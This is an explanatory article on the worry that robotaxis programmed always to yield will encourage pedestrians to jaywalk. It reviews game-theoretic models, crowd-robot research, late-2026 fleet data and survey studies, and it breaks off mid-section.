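# Robotaxis That Always Yield and the Jaywalking They May Encourage

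## The predicted feedback loop and the terms it rests on

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers with no human driver. Its designers make it stop for pedestrians, and since about 2016 researchers have warned that pedestrians will notice this and take advantage of it. They predict that a taxi that always yields will lead to more jaywalking, and that its passengers will face sudden stops and slow trips as a result. The same worry applies to automated vehicles in general, meaning any vehicle driven by software, including shuttles and test cars with a safety driver aboard.

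Suppose a woman in the middle of a block wants to reach a shop across the street. The nearest crosswalk is a minute's walk away, and a car is approaching at 40 kilometers per hour. If a person were driving, she would probably wait, since she couldn't be sure that the driver had seen her or would slow down. But the driver's seat is empty, so she steps out, and the car brakes to a stop. She has saved a minute and learned that this kind of car stops. Next time she may step out when the car is a little closer.

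The predicted feedback loop stretches that crossing over a whole city and several years. It has six links:

1. The robotaxi yields reliably, slowing or stopping for anyone who enters its path.
2. People learn to recognize robotaxis and to expect them to stop.
3. People cross in front of them more boldly, either more often or with less room to spare.
4. The cars stop more often and more abruptly.
5. Passengers bear the cost in discomfort and delay.
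6. The operator changes the car or the service.

Whether the loop reinforces itself depends on how the operator responds. If a company makes its cars slightly more assertive, pedestrians have a reason to be careful again, and the effect weakens. If it makes them brake earlier for anyone near the curb, stops may be gentler for a while, but more people may count on the cars to stop. The company could also keep its cars off the busiest streets, which would spare passengers the stops without changing what people expect of robotaxis.

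People don't have to learn all this firsthand. *Autonomous Vehicles that Interact with Pedestrians* (Rasouli and Tsotsos, 2018), a survey of research on crossing behavior, describes a study in which seeing one pedestrian break the law made others more likely to break it. Seeing a pedestrian obey the law had a weaker influence. If that holds around robotaxis, a few bold jaywalkers could lead many others at the same corner to jaywalk.

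### Who goes first today

Right of way is the legal right to go first. To yield is to slow or stop so that another road user can go first, regardless of who has the right of way. In most of the United States, drivers must yield to a person in a crosswalk, whether marked or unmarked. An unmarked crosswalk generally runs from corner to corner where two streets with sidewalks meet. Away from crosswalks, pedestrians must usually yield to cars, though drivers must still take care not to hit anyone.

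Jaywalking is crossing a street where or when the traffic rules do not allow it, such as crossing against a red signal or stepping out mid-block in front of a car that has the right of way. The rules differ by place, and in Britain pedestrians may cross most roads at any point.

The distinction between jaywalking and legal crossing matters when measuring the loop. A person who strides into an unmarked crosswalk in front of a robotaxi is not jaywalking, because the law already required the car to yield. Some of the bolder crossing that robotaxis encourage may be legal in this way. Adam Millard-Ball, a professor of environmental studies who analyzed the problem with game theory, told CityLab in *How Driverless Cars Could Empower Pedestrians* (2016) that "pedestrians have many more rights than they actually assert". People sometimes hold back even when they have the light, because they fear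 that a driver will not stop.

Law therefore only partly determines how pedestrians and drivers behave, and custom determines much of the rest. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* opens on a busy street in Rome, where locals cross calmly through the scooters because they know what drivers there will do, while tourists hesitate and then dash. The roboticist Rodney Brooks described the customs of his neighborhood in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in a January 2017 essay, *unexpected consequences of self driving cars*. On the residential streets, people cross anywhere. They often step partway into the road, expecting the second car to stop but not the first. At a stop sign, they look for a signal from the driver before walking in front of the car. In the busier Central Square nearby, pedestrians sometimes stop and wave through a driver who is waiting patiently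 to turn.

These habits can override the written rules. Rasouli and Tsotsos discuss a "psychological right of way" among drivers. At an intersection without signals, the law may require drivers to yield to traffic from the right, but the width of the street, its lighting or nearby shops can lead them not to. Drivers are also more likely to yield to a group of three or more pedestrians than to one person. The survey also describes a 34-year-old woman who followed the rules with extreme caution at stop and yield signs and had four accidents in four years, none of them legally her fault. In three of the four, another vehicle hit her from behind, and one of those vehicles was a police car. One case proves little about drivers in general, but it suggests that cars programmed to be as cautious could have similar accidents.

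The risk of injury is a more basic deterrent to crossing than law or custom. A pedestrian has far more to lose in a collision than a driver and usually cannot tell whether the driver is paying attention. That uncertainty keeps many people on the curb, including those with the right of way. A car that reliably sees pedestrians and stops for them removes most of that uncertainty.

### How a robotaxi comes to yield

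A robotaxi scans the street many times a second with cameras and other sensors, which on many models include radar and lidar (a device that measures distance with laser pulses). Software detects people in this data and tracks each person's position and speed. It then estimates where they could be over the next few seconds, typically as several possible paths with a probability for each. For example, a man at the curb will most likely stay there, but he may step out. The software compares the car's possible maneuvers, such as keeping its speed, easing off or braking, and rules out or heavily penalizes those that would bring the car too close to a path the man might take.

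The resulting behavior can come from training instead of a rule written by engineers. Pony AI's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), a quarterly filing by the Chinese robotaxi company, describes training its driving software by reinforcement learning, in which the software practices in simulated traffic and uses the results to improve its decisions. How readily such a car yields depends partly on how its developers score a near miss relative to a needless stop.

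Prediction is the weak point because people's movements do not always show what they intend to do. Brooks gives the example of a parent and child who are waiting on a corner for the school bus and do not intend to cross. *The dance between pedestrians and robocars* describes a pedestrian who walks toward the road intending to pass just behind an oncoming car, into the long gap that follows it. The driver assumes the pedestrian is about to step out, brakes, and waves them across in front. The unnecessary stop delays them both. Human drivers already make this mistake, and software designed to be very cautious could make it more often.

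How hard the car must brake depends on when the person steps out. Researchers use the term gap acceptance for a pedestrian's choice to enter the space ahead of an approaching vehicle, and they often measure the gap in seconds. Suppose a car moving at speed *v* would reach the pedestrian in *t* seconds. It has a distance of *vt* in which to stop. Stopping from speed *v* at a constant deceleration *a* takes a distance of *v*²/2*a*, so the car needs

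*a* = *v* / 2*t*

At 40 kilometers per hour, or 11.1 meters per second, a car with a gap of four seconds must decelerate at about 1.4 meters per second squared to stop in time, which is gentle. A two-second gap requires 2.8, and a one-second gap requires 5.6, which is hard braking, meaning deceleration well above what passengers find comfortable. The true figures are somewhat higher because the car travels some distance before its brakes take hold, but they are lower if the person clears the lane in time and the car only has to slow.

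Bolder crossing leads to harsher stops only if pedestrians leave shorter gaps or the cars are going faster. If people cross in front of robotaxis more often but leave the same gaps as before, passengers get more stops but no harsher ones. One study in the survey by Rasouli and Tsotsos found that pedestrians accept gaps of 2 to 7 seconds in Germany and 2 to 8 seconds in India. The shortest of these are already close to the point where a full stop becomes unpleasant.

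### Early statements of the worry

Millard-Ball's analysis reached the press in late 2016, and Brooks's essay followed within weeks. Brooks argued that a driverless car cannot exchange glances and gestures with people, so it has no good way to show that it has detected them. Its designers may therefore have to guarantee that it lets everyone go, which would make such cars "very wimpy drivers". People might tease them by pretending to step off the curb, which they do not try with human drivers for fear of the response. At a crosswalk in Central Square, a driverless car might be stuck for hours, because pedestrians who wave a patient human driver through would soon stop doing so for a car that could not acknowledge them. Brooks expected the delays to fall mostly on the human drivers behind and to lead to contempt for the cars. He also reported that at least one manufacturer was making its trial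 cars look identical to its ordinary models so that other drivers would not bully them, an attempt to interrupt the feedback loop by keeping people from recognizing the cars.

Brooks made the case again in IEEE Spectrum's *The Big Problem With Self-Driving Cars Is People*, predicting that the cars "will be pariahs". Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and former head of AI at the Chinese technology company Baidu, suggested in an interview that pedestrians could do some of the adjusting. Brooks discussed the remark in *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*. None of these writers could observe a city full of robotaxis. Brooks expected early ride-hailing services to stay in areas where strong habits of obeying walk signals already kept people and cars apart.

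### Where robotaxis run in late 2026

The services have since spread well beyond such areas. Waymo, a sister company of Google, has the largest fleet in the United States. It opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). By late October it was in 15 metropolitan areas (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). It had about 4,000 vehicles that month and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*).

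Pedestrians can learn only from cars they meet, so the density of cars matters more than the number of cities. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, reports Bloomberg's estimates of Waymo's fleet and service area in each region. Los Angeles has more than 900 cars in about 310 square kilometers, the San Francisco area more than 1,200 in about 860, and Houston just over 50 in 130, according to these estimates. That is roughly three cars per square kilometer in Los Angeles, one and a half around San Francisco and fewer than one in Houston. These are averages, and density will be much higher on busy downtown blocks.

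Using data from California's regulator, Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the state in September, or about 357,000 a week. In the third quarter, 47.9% of the miles that Waymo's cars drove in California had no rider aboard. An abrupt stop in an empty car makes no passenger uncomfortable, though it may delay the next one, and it still teaches the pedestrian that the car will yield.

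Outside the United States, the largest operators are Chinese. Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, had a presence in 30 cities by October 2026, but Huxiu's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026) notes that these range from test sites to cities with fully driverless service. In Wuhan, long its showcase, Apollo Go stopped taking paid rides after many of its cars halted abnormally in late March, and in November it was still running road tests there ahead of a phased return. It has expanded driverless commercial service in Dubai and is testing on open roads in London, according to 杨's *百度Q3财报* (2026). Pony AI reported 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and a target of 3,500 by the end of the year. In September it also began driverless trial rides for invited passengers in Zagreb. WeRide had more than 1,800 vehicles across 13 countries at the end of July, according to Huxiu's *小马智行* (2026).

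A resident of central San Francisco may therefore have watched robotaxis stop for people hundreds of times, while most people in most cities have never seen a robotaxi, so the two groups provide evidence on different questions.

### Which links each kind of evidence can test

Game theory can show that reliable yielding leads to bolder crossing if people weigh delay against danger in a particular way, but whether they do has to be tested. Questionnaires can measure recognition and what people say they would do, though Rasouli and Tsotsos note that respondents may not be honest or remember a traffic situation well. In a simulated street, a researcher can send a yielding car past the same person dozens of times, which makes simulation one of the few practical ways to watch people learn. But participants can't get hurt there, so they may not feel the fear that reliable yielding is supposed to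 remove.

Experiments with real vehicles restore some of the danger of crossing. Many use a "Wizard of Oz" setup, in which a human driver hides, sometimes inside a costume that looks like a car seat, so that pedestrians believe the car is driving itself. These experiments test whether people notice the missing driver and whether they cross differently when they do. However, researchers can learn little from a single encounter about habits that take months to form.

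Traffic recordings can capture bolder crossing and abrupt stops among people who do not know they are being studied. They cannot show why a person stepped out or whether that person had noticed that the car had no driver. Recordings also need a comparison, ideally with human-driven cars on the same streets and with the same streets a few years earlier, because people jaywalked before robotaxis existed and the predicted loop is a change in that behavior.

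News reports from robotaxi cities provide some evidence on recognition and are the main source on how operators respond. They are poor evidence of how common any behavior is, because reporters hear about the person who jumped in front of a robotaxi for fun but not about the thousands who waited at the curb. The useful evidence on the burden to passengers comes from measurements of braking and studies of how much braking riders will tolerate.

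## Game theory: why a car that always yields may lose every encounter

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses it to work out who goes first at a crosswalk when the car drives itself. The article first appeared online in October 2016, and several later models build on it.

Millard-Ball treats the encounter as a game of chicken. In the classic version, two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses, but both lose far more if neither swerves. At a crosswalk, the pedestrian can step out or wait, and the driver can yield or keep going.

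| | Driver yields | Driver keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian steps out** | Pedestrian crosses at once, driver loses a few seconds | Collision |
| **Pedestrian waits** | Both lose a few seconds | Driver passes at once, pedestrian loses a few seconds |

A pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium if neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. Two cells of the table qualify. In one, the driver keeps going and the pedestrian waits, and each choice is the best response to the other. The same is true when the pedestrian steps out and the driver yields. Local custom largely decides which equilibrium a street settles into. According to Scientific American, where pedestrians habitually wait, drivers don't expect anyone to step out, which makes stepping out more dangerous and waiting more sensible.

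On most streets today, pedestrians yield to cars because they have more to lose and can't be sure that the driver will stop. UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* adds the rare possibility that the driver is a sociopath, who would have an advantage in this game of chicken. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) notes that a good way to win is to behave like someone who prefers death to losing.

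A robotaxi company cannot build a car that might refuse to yield. *The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians* in Maclean's reported that Volvo and Google had promised to accept liability for collisions involving their vehicles. A company that accepts liability has a strong reason to make its cars stop for anyone in their path. Once a pedestrian is in the road, the software can only brake. She knows this before she steps out, so the equilibrium in which she waits disappears. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change*, Millard-Ball modeled two versions of the game, and the pedestrian gave way to a conventional car but won against a self-driving one. TransportXtra's *Self driving cars will pave way for people friendly streets says study* quotes him as writing that the cars are "fundamentally unable to win the game of chicken". He thought that, for the passenger, the ride would be like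 driving down a street full of unaccompanied five-year-olds.

Millard-Ball told the mapping company HERE, for its *Will autonomous cars really improve safety?*, that the model is "certainly not a prediction" because several outcomes are possible. Simple algebra shows how much the argument depends on how pedestrians weigh saving a few seconds against a small chance of injury.

### When stepping out pays

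Suppose that crossing now saves the pedestrian *b* seconds compared with waiting. A collision would be as bad for her as losing *C* seconds. The chance that the car does not yield is *q*. If she waits, she gains and loses nothing relative to the plan of waiting. If she steps out, she gains *b* with probability 1 − *q* and loses *C* with probability *q*. Stepping out is better on average when

(1 − *q*)*b* − *qC* > 0

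which rearranges to

*q* < *b* / (*b* + *C*)

As an illustration, let *b* be 10 seconds and *C* be 10 million seconds, or about 116 days. *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles* (Camara, Romano and colleagues, 2018) supports that order of magnitude, treating a real crash as millions of times worse than losing a second of commuting time. The pedestrian should then step out only if *q* is below about one in a million. Someone who would save a full minute can accept six in a million, which is still a very demanding standard.

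If human drivers fail to yield one time in ten, the probability of not yielding, *q*, is 100,000 times higher than the one-in-a-million threshold for crossing, so the pedestrian waits. A robotaxi that fails to stop once in ten million encounters is well below that threshold, so she crosses.

If a pedestrian cannot tell robotaxis from human-driven cars, even a small share of human drivers makes stepping out too risky. When 90% of cars are robotaxis that essentially always stop, and human drivers fail to yield 10% of the time, the chance that the next car fails to yield is 1%, still 10,000 times the threshold. Human drivers would have to make up fewer than one car in 100,000 before she could safely treat every car as a robotaxi. If she can tell them apart, the robotaxis' market share hardly matters, because she can step out in front of a robotaxi and wait for other cars, even if the town has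 only one robotaxi.

The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* notes Millard-Ball's caveat that people must be able to identify the cars, and that uncertainty during a slow rollout may keep them waiting at the curb. The need to identify the cars also explains why a manufacturer might disguise its test cars as ordinary ones, as Brooks reported.

The example overstates the danger by counting every failure to yield as a collision. A pedestrian who sees that a car isn't slowing can often step back, and the driver may brake late. If only one failure in 1,000 ends in a collision, her average loss per failure is equivalent to 10,000 seconds. The threshold rises to about one in 1,000, and she still waits in the mixed traffic. If she is nimble enough that only one failure in 100,000 hurts her, the average loss falls to 100 seconds and the threshold rises to about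 9%. She would then wait when every driver is human but step out when 90% of the cars are robotaxis, even if she couldn't tell which were which. The robotaxis' market share therefore matters for pedestrians who can still get back to the curb, while recognizing a robotaxi matters most for those who commit to the crossing or can't move quickly.

The rule also assumes that the pedestrian knows *q*, and nobody can learn odds of one in a million by watching traffic. A statistical rule of thumb is that after *n* trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A resident of San Francisco who has seen robotaxis stop 300 times can rule out a failure rate above 1%. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million stops. People who step out in front of robotaxis must rely on something else, such as the company's reputation, the sight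 of other people crossing or a general impression that these cars stop. Such impressions could make people bold after a handful of encounters, before the evidence justifies it. People could also lose that trust after news of a single crash.

Other cars complicate the pedestrian's choice further. On a street with two lanes in each direction, a robotaxi may stop in the near lane and block the view between her and a human driver passing in the next lane. Her risk for the whole crossing is then close to the human driver's rate of failure. A human driver behind the robotaxi may also hit it, but the people in the two cars bear most of that harm, so a pedestrian thinking only of herself would ignore it. Habits may also carry over from one kind of car to the other. In an article in Autonomous Vehicle International, researchers simulating pedestrians and cyclists among mixed fleets suggest, based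 on their models, that inconsistencies between automated and human-driven vehicles could even increase crashes during the transition.

### How much room the car needs

Millard-Ball added that the pedestrian has the advantage only if the car has enough distance to brake. Michieli and Badia (2018) built a game around that distance in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*. They call it an entry game, after the economic model in which a newcomer decides whether to enter a market and the established firm then responds. In their version, a pedestrian first decides whether to jaywalk, and the car then brakes or keeps going.

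The payoffs are differences between arrival times. Crossing one lane 3.75 meters wide at 1.4 meters per second takes about 2.67 seconds. A car at distance *d* and speed *v* arrives in *d*/*v* seconds if it keeps going, and later if it brakes. The solution has three cases:

- If the car would take longer than 2.67 seconds even without braking, the pedestrian crosses and the car keeps going.
- If the car would arrive too soon at full speed but late enough if it brakes, she crosses and the car brakes.
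- If the car would arrive too soon even while braking, she stays on the sidewalk.

Michieli and Badia simulated a million encounters with each kind of driver. The starting distance varied evenly between 10 and 50 meters, and every car braked at 2.5 meters per second squared. The pedestrian crossed more often in front of the automated car. But they assumed that car averaged 30 kilometers per hour and had no reaction delay, while the human driver averaged 50 kilometers per hour and took 1.5 seconds to react. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of software and of driving slowly.

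Their formulas make it possible to separate the two. If every car travels at exactly the average speed, the pedestrian crosses in the following share of encounters:

| | 30 km/h | 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Software, no reaction delay | 92% | 55% |
| Human driver, 1.5-second delay | 74% | 37% |

Michieli and Badia compared the top left cell with the bottom right. The two differ by 55 percentage points, of which speed accounts for about 37 and reaction time for about 18. A robotaxi that keeps up with surrounding traffic would lead to far fewer extra crossings than their simulation implies.

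The pedestrian in the entry game is as certain that a human driver will brake as that the software will, and expects only that the human will brake later, so the result does not depend on trust. Michieli and Badia relaxed this assumption slightly in one variant, where drivers' reaction times varied and the pedestrian relied on an average. She underestimated the delay in about 3% of encounters, and 0.036% of encounters ended in an accident.

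The feedback loop depends on the second case, in which the pedestrian can cross safely only if the car brakes. The range of distances this case covers varies with how hard she expects the car to brake. If the car is traveling at 30 kilometers per hour and brakes at 2.5 meters per second squared, she can step out when it is about 13 meters away. If she learned that it would brake at 5.6, the hard-braking figure from the earlier example, she could step out when it was just over 6 meters away. A car that brakes harder in emergencies therefore gives a selfish pedestrian more opportunities to cause an emergency by stepping out.

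Michieli and Badia also modeled a cyclist at a crosswalk facing a car that might be automated or human-driven. They assumed that the cyclist could tell which it was, and they set the payoffs by hand, with −500 for a cyclist hit while riding. The automated car always stopped, so the cyclist always rode across, whereas a human driver sometimes kept going and the cyclist sometimes yielded. Simulated collisions still fell as the share of automated cars rose. When they instead gave cars priority and fined anyone who crossed ahead of one, the cyclist waited and the car went, but they assumed that the fine was certain.

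### Two meanings of the freezing robot problem

Researchers often say that a car that yields to everyone has the freezing robot problem. The term comes from work on robots in crowds, where it originally meant something else.

In *Unfreezing the Robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) examined planning software that predicts where each person will walk and looks for a route that avoids them all. In a dense enough crowd, the software finds no route it rates as safe, so the robot stops or makes needless detours. An obvious possible cause is uncertainty, because the further ahead the software predicts, the larger the area in which each person might be, until those areas cover every way forward.

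Better predictions help in a sparse crowd but do not solve the problem. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, showed that a robot can freeze even with perfect predictions of each person's path. When people approach shoulder to shoulder, their predicted paths leave no gap, even though they would move apart to let the robot through. Trautman and Krause had traced the failure to software that treats people as if they would never adjust to the robot, whereas people get through crowds by making room for each other.

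Trautman tested this in 488 robot runs in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology. In crowds of nearly one person per square meter, software that anticipated cooperation did about as well as human operators steering the robot by remote control. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often.

Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, use the name in its later sense, for a vehicle that makes no progress because pedestrians have learned that it will always stop and exploit this. The two versions of the problem need different remedies. Trautman's robot underestimates people's willingness to make room, so teaching it to expect cooperation lets it move. A robotaxi that always yields may destroy that willingness, because nobody needs to make room for it. If so, teaching it to expect cooperation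 won't help.

Even then, losing every encounter is different from standing still. How long the car waits depends on how often people arrive. Suppose they reach a crosswalk at random, at an average rate of *r* per second, and the car needs a clear gap of *g* seconds to get through. Its average wait is

(exp(*rg*) − 1 − *rg*) / *r*

If a car needs a five-second gap between pedestrians to proceed, it waits less than half a second on average when one pedestrian arrives every 30 seconds, about eight seconds when one arrives every three seconds, and more than two minutes when one arrives every second. A robotaxi that always yields could therefore work well on a quiet street and be nearly useless outside a busy train station. Traffic signals change these figures by bunching pedestrians together, which leaves longer gaps between groups.

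### Sequential Chicken

Millard-Ball's game has a single decision, but a real pedestrian and driver adjust to each other as they approach. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and Markkula, 2018) models this as a series of small games of chicken, called Sequential Chicken. The model can describe two vehicles at an intersection without signs, or a vehicle and a jaywalker.

The vehicle and the pedestrian approach the same point along two straight paths at right angles. The model divides each path into boxes. The vehicle is *y* boxes from the meeting point and the pedestrian is *x* boxes away. On each turn, both choose a speed at the same moment without knowing the other's choice. SLOW moves them one box and FAST moves them two. If *a*<sub>Y</sub> and *a*<sub>X</sub> are the numbers of boxes that the vehicle and the pedestrian move, the next position is

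(*y* − *a*<sub>Y</sub>, *x* − *a*<sub>X</sub>)

Both players lose time until they reach their destinations, and a crash gives each a large penalty, U_crash. In the fullest statement of the model, *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) measure this penalty in seconds, as the time someone would give up to avoid the crash. A crash occurs when both players are in box 0 or box 1. The crash zone is two boxes long because a player moving FAST could otherwise jump over it. Neither player can stop completely, swerve or signal, so they communicate only through their speed.

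The value of a position, *v*(*y*, *x*), is the pair of results that the two sides can expect if both play optimally from there. Each position is a two-by-two game whose payoffs are the values of the positions that could come next:

| | Pedestrian SLOW | Pedestrian FAST |
|---|---|---|
| **Vehicle SLOW** | *v*(*y* − 1, *x* − 1) | *v*(*y* − 1, *x* − 2) |
| **Vehicle FAST** | *v*(*y* − 2, *x* − 1) | *v*(*y* − 2, *x* − 2) |

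This definition is recursive, since each value depends on values closer to the meeting point. The recursion stops because both sides always move forward, so every path through the game ends in a crash or an arrival. A computer can start from those endings and work backward, solving one small game at a time.

A one-step version shows what solving a small game involves. Suppose that going SLOW costs a player one second and a crash costs each side 100. The vehicle's result comes first in each cell:

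| | Pedestrian SLOW | Pedestrian FAST |
|---|---|---|
| **Vehicle SLOW** | −1, −1 | −1, 0 |
| **Vehicle FAST** | 0, −1 | −100, −100 |

Let *p* be the chance that the vehicle goes FAST. If the pedestrian goes SLOW, she loses one second whatever the vehicle does. If she goes FAST, she loses 100*p* seconds on average. These losses are equal when *p* is 1%. The vehicle faces the same calculation, so in the equilibrium where both sides randomize, each goes FAST 1% of the time, and they crash once in 10,000 encounters. If each side loses only 3 seconds in a crash instead of 100, each goes FAST a third of the time, and they crash in one encounter out of nine. A loss of 3 seconds best fitted the behavior of people in Soni and Fox's trial with a slow-moving vehicle.

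This is the earlier stepping-out rule in another form. The 100 seconds is the difference between the best outcome, in which the player goes first, and a crash, so it corresponds to *b* + *C* with *b* equal to one.

If *p* is zero, the vehicle never goes FAST. The pedestrian then loses nothing by going FAST and one second by going SLOW, so her best reply is always to go FAST. The vehicle loses a second at every encounter. Fox and colleagues therefore concluded that when position is the only signal, optimal play must include some chance of a collision.

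In the full game, matching choices at close range can lead to a crash. Suppose both sides are three boxes from the meeting point. If both go FAST, they reach box 1 together and crash. If both go SLOW, they reach box 2, and every move from there puts both of them in the crash zone. They avoid a crash only by choosing differently, and each does best to go SLOW about half the time. Camara and colleagues point out that two polite road users can therefore be nearly as dangerous as two aggressive ones. Farther away, matching choices matter less because the two sides still have time to choose differently. Soni and Fox describe the chance of yielding on a given turn as rising gradually toward one half as the two sides approach. Once one side yields and the other doesn't, both go FAST, and the side that didn't yield passes first.

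Camara and Fox present this as a solution to the freezing robot problem, because a small probability of collision gives pedestrians a reason to yield some of the time. The benefit seems more limited in the one-step version. In the randomizing equilibrium, the vehicle loses one second on average, the same as if it always yielded, so its threat only makes the pedestrian worse off. The vehicle gains only if people believe it will go FAST more often than the break-even rate. If they thought it went FAST 2% of the time, a pedestrian would lose two seconds on average by going FAST and one by waiting, so she would always wait.

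It is hard to see how people would come to believe this if the model assigns a realistic loss to a collision. If a crash counts as a loss of 10 million seconds and yielding as a loss of one, the break-even rate is one in 10 million. No pedestrian could tell that from zero by experience, so a threat large enough to deter a perfectly informed person is one that everyone else might not notice. A noticeable threat would have to be far more frequent and would injure some people. Camara and Fox call deliberately provoking crashes unethical and look for milder penalties, such as discomfort.

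The model's predictions also depend on which equilibrium the modeler selects. Each small game can have several, and a vehicle and a pedestrian who have never met have no shared history to help them choose. Fox and colleagues devised a selection rule for this situation, called meta-strategy convergence. If both sides have the same payoffs, the rule leads to the equilibrium in which both randomize. On real streets, however, strangers share customs and rights of way that can settle who goes first without either side randomizing.

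The choice of equilibrium matters more when one side has more to lose. Camara and Fox report that the weaker side then yields more often, while Soni and Fox describe the stronger side as yielding less and the pedestrian as behaving as before. The one-step randomizing equilibrium gives neither result. In it, each side goes FAST just often enough to leave the other indifferent between going and yielding, so each side's rate depends on the other's crash cost. If a crash costs the pedestrian 1,000 seconds and the vehicle only 10, she goes FAST 10% of the time and the vehicle 0.1%. It is hard to believe that pedestrians facing human drivers would be the bolder side when they have more to lose. Millard-Ball's simpler equilibrium, in which the pedestrian goes and the car yields, seems to better describe encounters with a robotaxi whose software is known to brake for everyone.

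People may also not play equilibrium strategies at all. A study in Kalantari's doctoral thesis (2023) found that interactions between drivers and pedestrians at crossings without signals "Are Not in Line With the Nash Equilibrium", as its title puts it. That weakens the case for taking exact probabilities from Sequential Chicken. The argument about a car that never goes FAST is stronger, because the pedestrian only has to notice that the car always stops and prefer not to wait. She doesn't have to calculate an equilibrium.

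Even that preference may be weaker than the models assume, since they leave out courtesy. In *Expectation vs. Reality*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2024) analyze traffic using psychological games, in which a player's payoff depends on what people expected as well as on what happened. Such games can represent fairness, reciprocity and regret. Suppose a pedestrian dislikes the embarrassment of making someone brake as much as she dislikes losing 10 seconds. She then has no reason to step out to save 10 seconds, even if the car is certain to stop. Brooks's neighbors in Central Square, who wave patient drivers through, seem to feel something similar. Whether they would feel it toward a robotaxi probably depends on whether they think of it as an empty machine or as a car with a passenger they would delay.

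## What people say and do in questionnaires and simulated streets

In the game models, a pedestrian steps out once she is sure enough that a car will stop. Researchers have tested this assumption by asking people what they would do in front of an automated vehicle and by having them cross virtual streets. Participants cross much more boldly in front of automated cars when they are told that the cars always yield. When participants have to form their own expectations, the results are mixed, and several studies have found that people hesitate more around automated cars than around human drivers.

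### Stated intentions

The clearest questionnaire evidence for the predicted loop comes from *Predicting pedestrians' intention to cross the road in front of automated vehicles* (2022), which compared people's intentions to make risky crossings in front of fully automated and human-driven vehicles. Respondents reported a stronger intention to cross in front of the automated vehicle in only some of the scenarios.

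The survey drew on the theory of planned behavior, a psychological model in which a person's intention to do something depends on whether she likes the idea, whether she thinks others would approve, and how easy she expects it to be. All three factors, along with trust in the vehicle, were associated with a stronger intention to cross. The link with trust fits the loop, in which people grow bolder because they come to count on the car. But respondents risk nothing by saying they would cross, and it is unclear how many more people would actually step into the road.

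A French survey points the other way. Bonneviot, Coeugnet and Brangier (2023), in *How to improve pedestrians' trust in automated vehicles*, asked 731 people in December 2021 to imagine crossing in front of an automated car. Respondents rated a series of statements from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), with these average results:

| Behavior in front of an automated car | Average rating |
|---|---|
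| Crossing at a pedestrian crossing | 4.96 |
| Crossing where there is no pedestrian crossing | 2.38 |
| Crossing before the car has fully stopped | 2.32 |
| Crossing while looking at a phone or chatting | 2.14 |

Most respondents did not expect to jaywalk in front of the car. The survey had no matching question about ordinary cars, so the 2.38 could be higher or lower than people's usual willingness to jaywalk.

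About 37% of survey respondents said they usually cross before a conventional car has stopped, but only 17% expected to do so with an automated one. The average ratings were 2.91 and 2.32, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, which researchers would usually call small to moderate. However, respondents were describing a habit with conventional cars and guessing about automated ones, which most of them had probably never encountered. Their trust that an automated car would stop averaged 3.36, slightly below the middle of the scale. Their caution may therefore reflect unfamiliarity, which the loop hypothesis predicts will fade.

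The same survey suggests that people may become more willing to cross away from a crossing as their trust in automated cars grows. When Bonneviot and colleagues showed respondents an automated car with bands of lights that signaled its intentions, trust rose to 3.88 and willingness to cross this way rose from 2.38 to 2.71. An animated driver on the windshield raised the two figures to 4.00 and 2.82. Roadside posts with their own traffic lights raised trust to 4.05, but respondents were less willing to cross against a red light on the posts, with an average of 2.34.

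In a more dangerous scenario, a second car overtook the stopped automated one while a pedestrian was crossing, and the display flashed a warning. Willingness to cross, on a scale from 1 to 6, averaged between 3.35 and 3.49, depending on the display. Bonneviot and colleagues conclude that the average participant would cross despite the warning, but these averages are just below the scale's midpoint of 3.5. They are still surprisingly high, given that crossing could be fatal. Some respondents may have been thinking only of the car that had stopped.

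Other questionnaires measure a more general attitude. Deb, Strawderman and colleagues (2017), in *Development and Validation of a Questionnaire to Assess Pedestrian Receptivity*, surveyed 482 people in the United States, aged 18 to 71. Their 16 items fall into three groups: safety, interaction and compatibility. Several later experiments use this questionnaire to describe their participants, but a high score doesn't mean that someone would exploit a robotaxi, because a person who would calmly use a crosswalk in front of one could score as high as a person who would jaywalk.

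Written questions also don't require people to watch a vehicle approach and decide whether to cross. Ye, Che and colleagues (2026), in *Wait or cross*, tried to recreate some of that decision by showing 603 people virtual-reality video of automated trucks driving in a convoy. On average, participants let five gaps go by and accepted one of about 5.35 seconds. Perceived risk had the strongest influence on the gap they chose, and people who trusted the trucks more saw less risk. Participants who often broke traffic rules in daily life accepted shorter gaps. Trucks are bigger than robotaxis and take longer to stop, so the 5.35-second figure probably doesn't apply to robotaxis, but trusting robotaxis may similarly make people see less risk and cross more boldly.

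### Low risk or the lack of a driver

Someone might step out in front of a robotaxi but not in front of a human driver because the robotaxi may be less likely to hit her, or because she may feel freer to impose on a machine. An experiment in *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* (Şahin, Hemesath and Boll, 2022) helps to separate these two reasons.

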